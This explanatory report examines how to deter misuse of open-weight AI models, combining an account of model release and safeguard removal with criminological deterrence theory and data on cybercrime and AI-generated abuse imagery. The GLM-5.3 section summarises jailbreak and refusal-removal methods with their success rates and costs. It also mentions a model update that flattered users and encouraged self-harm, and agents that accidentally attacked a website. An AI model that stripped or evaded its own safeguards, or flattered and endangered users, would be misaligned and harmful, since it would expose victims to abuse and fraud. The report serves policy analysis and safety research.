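# Deterring misuse of open-weight AI models when offenders are rarely identified

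## What changes when anyone can download an AI model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies and research groups publish many such models, and most people who download them want to write software, translate documents or make pictures. Some use them to make sexual images of children or of adults who never consented, to break into computers, or to defraud people. Safety researchers also worry that someone will use a model to prepare a weapon capable of mass killing.

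The law usually tries to deter misuse by threatening to punish the offender, here the person who uses a model to commit or prepare a harmful act. That threat depends on someone being able to find the offender. When the model runs on a private machine, its developer can't see how it is used, and the police often have no leads. Discouraging misuse under those conditions is a problem for both criminology and computer science, and it starts with what a company gives up when it publishes a model.

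### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Larger models have many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights contain everything the model can do, and they are stored in files that anyone who has them can copy.

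Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it handles medical shorthand. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a crime. Refusal is therefore learned behavior, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

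With a hosted model, the weights never leave the provider's servers. The user sends a request through a website or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), and the server runs the model and returns only the answer. A model can start out hosted and later be released for download. When the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights, which gave control of the model to anyone who downloaded them.

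### What a provider can do, and what survives release

A provider can ask who its users are before it serves them. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, offers a version of Claude Fable 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, called Mythos. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that only vetted organisations could use it. The developer of an open-weight model can require people to fill in a registration form before downloading it, but anyone who downloads the files can pass them on to people who haven't registered.

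Requests to a hosted model all run on the provider's machines, so the provider can log them and search the log for patterns of abuse. An investigator would also ask for these records, which are tied to an account and often to a payment card. After release, they do not exist. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can then no longer observe or trace how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse, or connect a particular misuse to its source. This makes harmful uses harder to prevent and remedy, and developers do not know when someone has removed the safeguards. The admission carries some weight because Z.ai, whose business depends on open releases, wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues add that providers of closed models also have only a narrow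 view of downstream use. A provider sees the request and the answer, but seldom what the user does next.

Filters are not much more effective. A provider can block harmful requests or answers with a separate program that sits between the user and the model, and the user cannot tamper with it. A developer can also publish a filter alongside open weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Such filters therefore do nothing against a determined offender. They still protect against accidents and stop unsophisticated users, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

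A developer cannot suspend the account of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because running it requires no account with the developer. The developer can still enforce its licence terms, but only against a person it can identify.

A developer can withdraw a model from all users only if it controls every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which removed the faulty one for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. Governments can also restrict access to hosted models. In June 2026 Anthropic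 suspended access to Claude Fable 5 when the US government restricted who could use it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 a day later.

Release is irreversible because nobody has a list of who holds the files, the files run without contacting the developer, and each holder can make more copies. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and an offender who finds the flaw useful will not. Taking down the official download still slows the spread, and a better successor may draw ordinary users away from the old version, but neither step removes the copies people already have.

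### Why developers release weights anyway

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that a hosted model does not allow. They can look for biases and security flaws, test the developer's claims, and study the weights directly, as some research on how models work internally requires. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in early 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best of its time. Open weights also let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model that was not meant for them, and prevent a few firms from deciding who can use AI and at what price.

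Defenders also benefit from downloadable models, because a provider's safeguards cannot always distinguish them from attackers and may block their requests. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that when OpenAI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for its defence because closed models had failed to help. The paper's own team had also seen Claude Fable 5 and an OpenAI model refuse its security requests.

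Privacy is the benefit hardest to separate from the risk. A clinic or a law firm can run a model on its own machines so that no confidential file leaves the building. Running a model locally also hides an offender's activity, and no technical setting can limit this privacy to legitimate users. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That judgement depends on the model, and is easier to accept for a small translation system than for one that can build cyberattacks.

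### When the refusals come off: GLM-5.3

The only provider safeguards that remain in a downloaded model are its built-in refusals, and people can remove those. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them onerous. A copy altered to no longer refuse harmful requests is called an uncensored variant. Once someone with the skill to make one publishes it, others can download it without needing that skill.

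GLM-5.3 shows how much it can matter that anyone can download a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) published Anthropic's tests of the model on 29 September, about a month after its weights were released. The blogger Vonk (2026) sets out the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. One test, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, about 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

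An attacker with a 12% success rate can afford to keep trying, because a failed attempt costs little. In another trial Vonk reports, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, built an attack on Chrome from a known bug with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The team also tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. Two left the weights unchanged and worked 64% and 92% of the time. The third altered the weights, and the model complied every time. None of the three methods succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, in part because users of a hosted model cannot access its weights. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the altered copy refused between 2% and 12%, compared with over 90% for the original, and it answered science questions as well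 as before. Altering the weights cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

Anthropic's conclusion suits its commercial interests, as Vonk observes, because it sells a competing product and keeps its own weights closed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no product to sell, had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best US models. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the leading model scored 100%. These scores are very different from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial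 credit. CAISI also tested the US models with their safeguards off, but the relevant comparison for an offender is between an open-weight model stripped of refusals and a hosted model that still has them. The four-month lead matters much less in that comparison.

It is less clear whether offenders have made use of this. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an argument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the case for banning open models is weaker because, by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time. Public attribution also requires someone to learn which model an attacker ran, and the developer has no logs to consult. The lack of attributions could therefore mean that there were few attacks or that investigators cannot tell what the attackers used.

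### Who can run the largest models

A person can download GLM-5.3 and still lack the hardware to run it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that its base model has 700 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 700 gigabytes of fast memory, many times what a good home computer has, so running it takes data-centre hardware. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

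That holds for now, but offenders can rent the hardware by the hour, and a smaller related model such as GLM-5.3-Flash may be capable enough for their purposes. Renting restores some of the traceability lost when a model is released, because the company that owns the machines has a record of the customer and the payment. Many image generators are small enough to run on a laptop, so using them leaves no rental record. Vonk makes the illustrations for his site on his own laptop.

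### Three kinds of misuse

Of the misuses of AI models, making abusive sexual images depends most directly on open weights. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), has observed that offenders prefer open models for making CSAM because they run offline on the offender's own device, where nobody moderates their use, according to a talk by the MIT researcher Stephen Casper (Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The same tools produce sexual images of adults without their consent. An offender needs only a cheap computer and may never have to contact another person.

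Cybercrime depends only partly on open-weight models, since criminals also trick hosted models into helping and plenty of fraud needs no AI. But open weights give criminals a tool that no provider can take away during an operation. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 past its limits. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects fine-tuned open models to run, with hardly any human supervision, long scams that build a victim's trust before taking money. Labour has always limited how many victims one swindler can pursue, and a model would lift that limit.

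For mass-casualty weapons, the concern is help with knowledge and planning. Tse and colleagues list biological threats among the outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable. A model could explain, troubleshoot and save time, though it cannot supply a pathogen or a laboratory. A hosted provider might notice a run of alarming questions and step in months before an attack. That warning is lost when someone asks the same questions of a private copy, and it matters far more than a later conviction when an attack could kill so many people.

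### From developer to victim

All three kinds of misuse follow roughly the same steps, but only some of those steps involve someone who can be identified and located.

| Step | What happens | Identifiable party |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Yes, usually a company, though often in another country |
| Model host | Stores the files and serves downloads | Yes, a company such as Hugging Face |
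| Altered copy | Someone fine-tunes the model, perhaps to remove refusals, and uploads the result | In part: the host sees an account, which may carry no real name |
| Offender | Runs the copy in private | Usually none |
| Delivery channel | A social network, email service or payment firm carries the harm; for a weapon, a supplier sells the materials | Yes, usually a company |
| Victim | Suffers the harm | Usually, though some victims never learn of it |

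Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several countries, which makes it hard to settle who is responsible for a harm. The developer can say that it released a model that refused harmful requests, and the person who removed the refusals may be known only by a pseudonym on a website that lists, by Casper's count, some 7,000 models altered this way.

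An offender who makes abusive images of a child from ordinary photographs and keeps them on a private disk uses no delivery channel, and the child's family may never find out. The last identifiable company that dealt with the offender is the website that supplied the model.

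## What does deterrence theory predict when few offenders are caught?

Governments that can't catch many offenders are often tempted to impose harsher punishments on the few they catch. Whether that discourages anyone depends on how people weigh an unlikely punishment against a likely gain. Economists and criminologists have studied this for more than fifty years, mostly with burglars, robbers and drug dealers in mind.

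### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice like any other. Offenders need no special psychology in his account. They differ from other people because they face different costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a person offends when

G > p × S

where G is the gain from the offence, p is certainty (the probability that the authorities catch and sanction the offender) and S is severity (the size of the sanction, in the same units as the gain). The product p × S is the expected sanction.

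Suppose a fraud would bring in $3,000, and the punishment would be as bad for the fraudster as losing $100,000. With a 2% chance of punishment, the expected sanction is $2,000, so the fraud is worthwhile on average. Doubling either the chance to 4% or the punishment to $200,000 raises the expected sanction to $4,000, which is more than the fraud would bring in. Both changes would equally deter a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome.

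Raising the chance of punishment costs the state more than raising the penalty, because catching more people takes police, judges and juries, while a legislature can lengthen a sentence with a vote. Becker showed that if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would let the chance of punishment fall almost to zero and raise the penalty to compensate. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders. The same logic would support harsher sentences for misusing AI. The basic model gives no reason to reject them, so the case for catching more offenders instead has to rest on factors the model leaves out.

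### Why certainty might count for more

One candidate is the offender's attitude to risk. Becker's full model replaces money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person. The expected utility of an offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment in money terms. Raising p makes the whole loss, from U(Y) down to U(Y − f), more likely. Raising f only adds a slice at the end of that loss. For someone with a taste for risk, the last slice hurts less than the average one, so a 10% rise in certainty deters more than a 10% rise in severity. For someone who dislikes risk the order is reversed.

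Judges had long said that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker inferred from this that offenders prefer risk, at least across the range of punishments they actually face. Because he inferred that preference from the same pattern it is supposed to explain, it adds little independent support for the judges' claim.

Impatience is a firmer reason. Becker treats a prison term as a discounted sum, in which later years weigh less. If each year weighs 0.85 times as much as the one before, a sentence of n years weighs 1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15. Doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty then raises its weight only from 5.35 to 6.41.

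| Change in sentence | Weight before | Weight after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year to 2 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 85% |
| 5 years to 10 | 3.71 | 5.35 | 44% |
| 10 years to 20 | 5.35 | 6.41 | 20% |
| 20 years to 40 | 6.41 | 6.66 | 4% |

Doubling a ten-year sentence therefore adds only about 20% to the expected sanction, while doubling the certainty of punishment adds 100%. No sentence, however long, can count for more than 6.67 undiscounted years. These results depend on the annual discount factor of 0.85, which is only illustrative. At 0.95, going from ten years to twenty adds 60%, but anyone who discounts the future still gives the second decade less weight than the first.

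Harsher penalties also stop adding deterrence once an offender has nothing left to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, which deals with accidents and civil damages, Shavell (1986) calls people judgment-proof when they can't fully pay what a court has found they owe. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do will take part in harmful activities too often. The same limit applies to criminal fines. A swindler who has only $5,000 loses $5,000 whether the fine is $50,000 or $5 million. Prison can punish people who have no money, but they can't serve longer than the rest of their lives.

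Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who can't pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters here because compulsory insurance can help with the first problem but not the second. A person who defrauds strangers with an uncensored variant may well present both. One attraction of holding model hosts and platforms responsible is that they have assets and can be found.

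The last reason concerns the social consequences of getting caught. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, points out that an arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing. These consequences may be far worse than the legal penalty, and they depend much more on getting caught than on the length of the sentence. A teacher arrested for making sexual images of children has probably lost his career before any trial, and adding five years to the maximum sentence changes that very little. Social consequences should matter much less to a professional fraudster whose friends are in the same business. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that repeat offenders have already suffered the social consequences of being known as criminals.

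### What longer sentences have done

Early studies compared crime rates across US states with different levels of punishment. Their results are hard to interpret because crime also affects punishment. A state with rising crime may imprison more people or run short of cells. Prisons also prevent crime by physically keeping offenders away from victims (incapacitation), and most of these studies could not separate that effect from fear of punishment. Nagin sets these studies aside and relies on five with better designs.

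Three of the studies found no clear deterrent effect. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when young people leave the juvenile courts and face much heavier penalties. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men. When they legally became adults, their estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began taking people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were far longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond with similar cities and detected no deterrent effect.

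California's "three strikes" law, which set a minimum of 25 years in prison for a third serious offence, had a small effect for so severe a threat. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser. The two groups were alike in age, race and time served, but arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of the extra imprisonment far exceeded the benefit. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) cites an estimate by Zimring and colleagues that the law cut felonies across the whole population by at most 2%.

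In the remaining study, a randomised trial of people who had not paid court-ordered fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Jail was also close to certain for anyone who still refused. Nagin interprets the five studies together as showing that punishment has diminishing returns. The first months matter, but adding years to an already long sentence has little or no further effect. Discounting predicts this pattern, although the studies can't show that it is the cause.

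Ignorance of the law may contribute too. Offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). Someone who doesn't know the maximum penalty for an offence is unlikely to notice when the legislature raises it.

### What the evidence on certainty covers

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that police and decent legal jobs reduce crime, but far less evidence that more severe sanctions do.

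The most convincing studies use sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. During terrorism alerts in Washington, DC, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and Klick and Tabarrok found that crime there fell. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols in a random selection of the small areas that generated the most calls to the police, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin also cites Braga's review of nine evaluations of such "hot spots" policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. Crime did not simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some cases it fell there too.

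Nagin narrows the principle that certainty of punishment deters crime to certainty of *apprehension*, because almost all the evidence concerns whether offenders are caught. Before an offender is punished, the police must catch them, a prosecutor must bring charges, a court must convict, and a judge must impose a sentence. Certainty in Becker's sense is the product of the probabilities of all four steps. There is no comparable evidence that higher conviction rates, or mandatory prison after conviction, deter crime.

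For private misuse of AI, even this narrower principle may overstate the deterrent effect. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages people from committing a crime. He found little evidence that responding faster to calls or investigating better makes arrests more likely, partly because victims usually call long after the offender has left. Since nobody patrols private laptops, police can only investigate misuse after it happens, and that is the kind of policing with the least evidence of deterrence.

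A case from Denmark suggests the same. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crime rose sharply, but fraud changed much less. Visible policing had apparently been limiting the crimes that police could see. This is only one wartime case, but of these crimes, fraud most resembles online offending.

### The threshold

People respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk. Becker's model implies that any increase in perceived risk should deter someone, because a few people are always nearly indifferent between offending and not offending. In *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory*, Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues (2012) tested whether such an increase has the same effect at every level of perceived risk.

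Loughran and colleagues used data from a long-running study of 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom courts had found guilty of serious offences, mostly felonies. Interviewers followed them for seven years, asking how likely they thought they were to get caught for various crimes and what crimes they had committed. Loughran and colleagues first fitted a straight line, which showed a moderate deterrent effect. But when they used a method that lets the data determine the shape of the curve, they found that perceived risk deterred offending only above a threshold somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. Above that, offending fell as perceived risk rose, and much faster near the top of the scale.

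*Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), a later summary of the project, puts the lower threshold at 30% and the point of acceleration at 90%. Their explanation is that offenders don't find the threat credible below the lower threshold, so a slight increase has no effect.

If the same curve held for people who misuse AI models, small improvements in detection would deter almost nobody. Raising the chance of capture from 1% to 3% triples the expected sanction in Becker's formula, but for someone who estimates the risk correctly, the threshold curve is still flat at 3%, and even at 20%. Few people would guess that police catch close to 30% of such offenders.

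The number may well not apply directly to people who misuse AI models. The study's participants were about 16 on average when they joined, 84% were male, and all had already been through the courts. Adolescents reason about risk roughly as well as adults, but they are worse at controlling impulses and resisting their friends. An adult planning a fraud at a computer has more time to think and may have more to lose. In research on domestic violence in Milwaukee, which the 2015 summary cites, arrest deterred married, employed men but made unmarried, unemployed men more violent. A 10% risk of being caught might well deter a middle-aged man with a job and a family but not a teenager with a record. The number also comes from a correlation in survey answers, and people who think they will never get caught may differ from the rest in other ways.

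Some theorists expect the opposite pattern when the perceived risk of being caught is very low. Mapping Ignorance relays an argument from Durlauf and Nagin that small changes in that risk could have large effects, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. A frightening news story about one arrest might then deter people more than the odds of being caught justify. The argument is plausible, but it is a suggestion about how people could behave, whereas the threshold comes from data on people who had offended.

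Experience may reconcile the two. Anwar and Loughran, using the same interviews, found that young offenders raised their estimate of the risk slightly after an arrest and lowered it after crimes that went undetected. Those with long criminal careers hardly changed their estimates, presumably because they felt they already knew the odds. A beginner may have an exaggerated fear of the police, which a small amount of visible enforcement could sustain. Someone who has made hundreds of abusive images without consequence has learned from experience that the risk is low.

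An offender's cumulative risk of capture may grow with each offence. If each offence carries an independent 1% chance of capture, the chance of at least one capture over 50 offences is about 40%. An offender who considered this cumulative risk would be past the threshold for deterrence, but the evidence on learning suggests that most people focus on how their last few attempts went.

In the Philadelphia and Phoenix data, among people who thought the risk of capture was very low, those who were less sure of their estimate were more deterred from crimes that bring in money. Police might use this by making enforcement unpredictable, concentrating on one forum or one kind of fraud for a few weeks and then moving to another. But Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest changed the perceived risk only for similar crimes, so a campaign against online fraud would probably not deter people who make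 sexual images.

### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald argue in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* that severity seems to matter little because of how many studies model it. If the arrest rate is 40%, half of those arrested are convicted, and the average sentence is ten years, then the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years. If any of the three is zero, so is the expected punishment. Many studies instead added the three as separate terms, which tests whether long sentences deter regardless of whether anyone serves them. Of the 39 analyses that Mendes and McDonald surveyed, from 33 published studies, almost none that added the terms found an effect of severity, while most that multiplied them did.

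*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* extends this criticism to the claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which it attributes to how researchers specify their models. It quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years, when the expected prison time is the same.

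The critics are right that certainty without any penalty deters nobody, and Nagin agrees. The critics' statistical evidence is less persuasive. Mendes and McDonald predict the crime rate using total time served divided by the number of offences. Because the number of offences is also the numerator of the crime rate, any error in counting offences pushes the two figures in opposite directions. Durlauf and Nagin describe the same fault in early studies of certainty, where it could produce an apparent deterrent effect even if there was none.

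Better evidence on severity comes from sentence enhancements, which add years to a prison term. Since the offender would have been in prison at first anyway, any immediate fall in crime must be due to deterrence. In *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Kessler and Levitt used this idea to estimate that California's Proposition 8 of 1982 cut the crimes it covered by 4% in the first year. But they used data from only alternate years. Webster, Doob and Zimring added the missing years and found that the decline had begun before the law passed.

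A study of Italian prisoners found a larger effect. The prisoners were released early but had to serve the rest of their sentences if they reoffended. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reports that each 10% increase in the prospective sentence led to 7.4% fewer convictions. It also gives another possible explanation, which is that prisoners with less time left to serve had spent longer in overcrowded prisons, and this may have made them more likely to reoffend. The police had also caught these people before and could easily find them again, so the threat was credible in a way that it isn't for an anonymous user of a downloaded model.

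Even if the critics are right that the certainty and severity of punishment count equally, harsher sentences can add little deterrence when certainty is very low. Suppose courts punish one offence in 500, with ten years in prison. The expected punishment is about a week per offence. Doubling the sentence to 20 years adds another week, and so does punishing one offence in 250. But a ten-year sentence can grow perhaps fivefold before it exceeds the offender's remaining life, while certainty could in principle grow 500-fold. The argument for severity is better where the law imposes no penalty at all, as may be the case for making sexual images of adults in a place that has only banned sharing them. The evidence is strongest for going from no penalty to a modest one, provided that offenders believe someone will enforce it.

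### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens offenders with a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial discourages the act by making it harder or less likely to succeed. For example, a bank that delays large transfers to new recipients makes fraud less worthwhile even if it never learns who the fraudsters are.

Two more terms in Becker's condition show the difference. Let q be the probability that the attempt succeeds and c the cost of making it. A person then offends when

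q × G > p × S + c

As the chance of being caught, p, approaches zero, the expected sanction does too, and an attack is worth attempting whenever q × G > c, where q is the chance of success, G is the prize and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a cyberattack costs $20 to attempt and works one time in eight. It is worth trying for any prize above $160. If defenders cut the success rate to one in 80 and the attacker's cost rises to $200, the prize has to exceed $16,000. These changes deter attackers without anyone having to identify them, and they deter casual offenders first because their prizes are small.

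Deterrence and denial can be hard to separate. A patrol car on the corner makes a robbery both riskier and harder to carry out, and hot-spots experiments can't show how much of the benefit comes from each. Denial affects everyone, so the delayed transfer also inconveniences people buying a house. Denial works only at a point the offender has to pass through, and offenders can look for a way round it. The hot-spots studies found no displacement of street crime, but that may not hold online, where changing to another website takes far less effort than moving to another neighbourhood.

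### Offenders whom no penalty moves

The law can influence people who never calculate their odds of being caught. Fagan and Piquero, who studied the same young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix, describe legal socialisation, the process by which people come to accept the law's rules as their own and regard the authorities as fair. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate as a joke might stop once he learns that it is a crime, whatever the sentence. This kind of influence doesn't require catching offenders, but it only works on people who are willing to listen.

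Experienced offenders who have concluded that nobody is looking for them are harder to deter. A higher maximum sentence doesn't affect them, because they believe they have no chance of being caught. The same applies to a fraudster who lives where the local police won't arrest him. Even if investigators identify him, his risk doesn't change unless he travels. He will rightly leave his estimate of that risk unchanged when more people are convicted in other countries.

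Punishment may also fail to deter someone preparing a mass-casualty weapon, but for a different reason. If he expects to die in the attack, or values the result above his own life, no sanction can outweigh his gain, even if he is certain to be caught afterwards. A long sentence can still deter a supplier or accomplice who hopes to go on living. For the attacker, the only terms left in the condition are the money and effort the attempt takes and its chance of success.

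## How often are people who misuse open-weight models caught?

Nobody publishes the share of people misusing open-weight models who get caught, and it cannot be calculated from existing records. The number caught is unknown because police and courts file cases under the offence, such as fraud or possession of illegal images, and seldom record which model the offender used. The total number of offenders is also unknown, because victims leave many offences unreported and never learn of others. Someone who makes illegal images on a laptop and shows them to nobody would be missing from both figures.

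Records often don't show that AI was involved. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from technology companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files from reports between January 2023 and December 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports labelled just over 11,000.

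The closest substitutes for a direct figure cover wider groups, such as everyone who commits cybercrime. They are at least enough to tell whether the chance of being caught is closer to one in three or one in a thousand.

### Cybercrime: a million complaints and a few hundred sentences

In 2025 the FBI logged more than one million cybercrime complaints, its highest annual total so far, with reported losses of $20.87 billion. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* compares this with a US Sentencing Commission count of 2,590 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web. That is about 320 people a year, or one for roughly every 3,100 complaints made in 2025.

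This ratio could be wrong in either direction. The FBI received fewer complaints in the years that the Sentencing Commission studied, so the ratio for those years must have been higher. State courts also convict people, and federal prosecutors charge many online swindlers with plain fraud, which the commission's categories may miss. But many victims never complain to the FBI.

An older estimate is about ten times higher. In 2018 Third Way, a think tank in Washington, compared arrests for computer crime with complaints to the FBI and found that about 0.3% of reported incidents led to an arrest. Its data came from the mid-2010s, before anyone could download a capable language model, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Third Way also counted arrests, which outnumber sentences, so the gap does not show that enforcement has got worse.

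*The Funnel of Justice*, by Charlotte Hooper of the victim-support organisation The Cyber Helpline, reports that 36% of cybercrime victims in England and Wales go to the police, compared with 79% of victims of offline crime (summarised in SecureWorld, 2024). Police then close 87% of cybercrime cases without investigating them. If the 36% and 87% figures describe the same offences, police investigate about 5% of cybercrimes (0.36 × 0.13), and most of those investigations presumably end without a conviction. Hooper also found that police take no further action in 98% of cyber-enabled crimes, which are older offences, such as fraud or stalking, committed online. The Cyber Helpline wants more money and training for this work, so it has a reason to stress the worst numbers, but the American figures are no more encouraging.

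These rates are per offence, but a criminal presumably cares about the risk to himself. One fraudster can generate hundreds of complaints, and police need to catch him only once. If the average offender accounts for 10 complaints a year, a million complaints come from 100,000 offenders, and 320 sentences mean that 0.3% of them are sentenced. If the average is 100 complaints, there are 10,000 offenders and the share is about 3%. No one knows the true average, and this uncertainty affects the result more than any other.

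An offender's country matters at least as much. According to TechTarget, every significant cybercrime conviction of recent years involved a defendant in a country that cooperated with the United States on extradition. Georgia extradited Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms for several hacking groups, and in May 2026 he received eight and a half years in prison. Dmitry Khoroshev, whom US prosecutors accuse of running the LockBit ransomware group, has been under indictment since 2024 and probably lives in Russia. Someone in his position has almost no chance of receiving an American prison sentence, even if the evidence is strong.

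TechTarget links none of these cases to an open-weight model. But investigators usually have to find an attacker and seize the machine before they can learn what the attacker ran locally, so prosecutions are a poor guide to how many cybercriminals use such models.

### What the counts of abuse images measure

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate nearly tripled. The number of AI-generated videos grew faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

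Some of this growth may reflect where the IWF's analysts look. But by October, Report Remove, a British service that helps children block explicit images of themselves, had received more reports of faked or manipulated images in 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Those reports don't depend on where the IWF's analysts search, so the increase is probably real. AI-generated material is still a fairly small proportion of the reports the IWF handles, according to the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026).

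It is hard to estimate how many people made the images from an image count alone. One person with a suitable computer could have generated 6,310 images in a few days, or thousands of people could have made one or two each.

NCMEC's numbers are much larger and easier to misread. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 total includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services, which contained nothing that police could act on. The figure of about 400,000 that people also give for 2025 leaves those reports out. NCMEC breaks the total down as follows, and each number is a minimum.

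| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, from other reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
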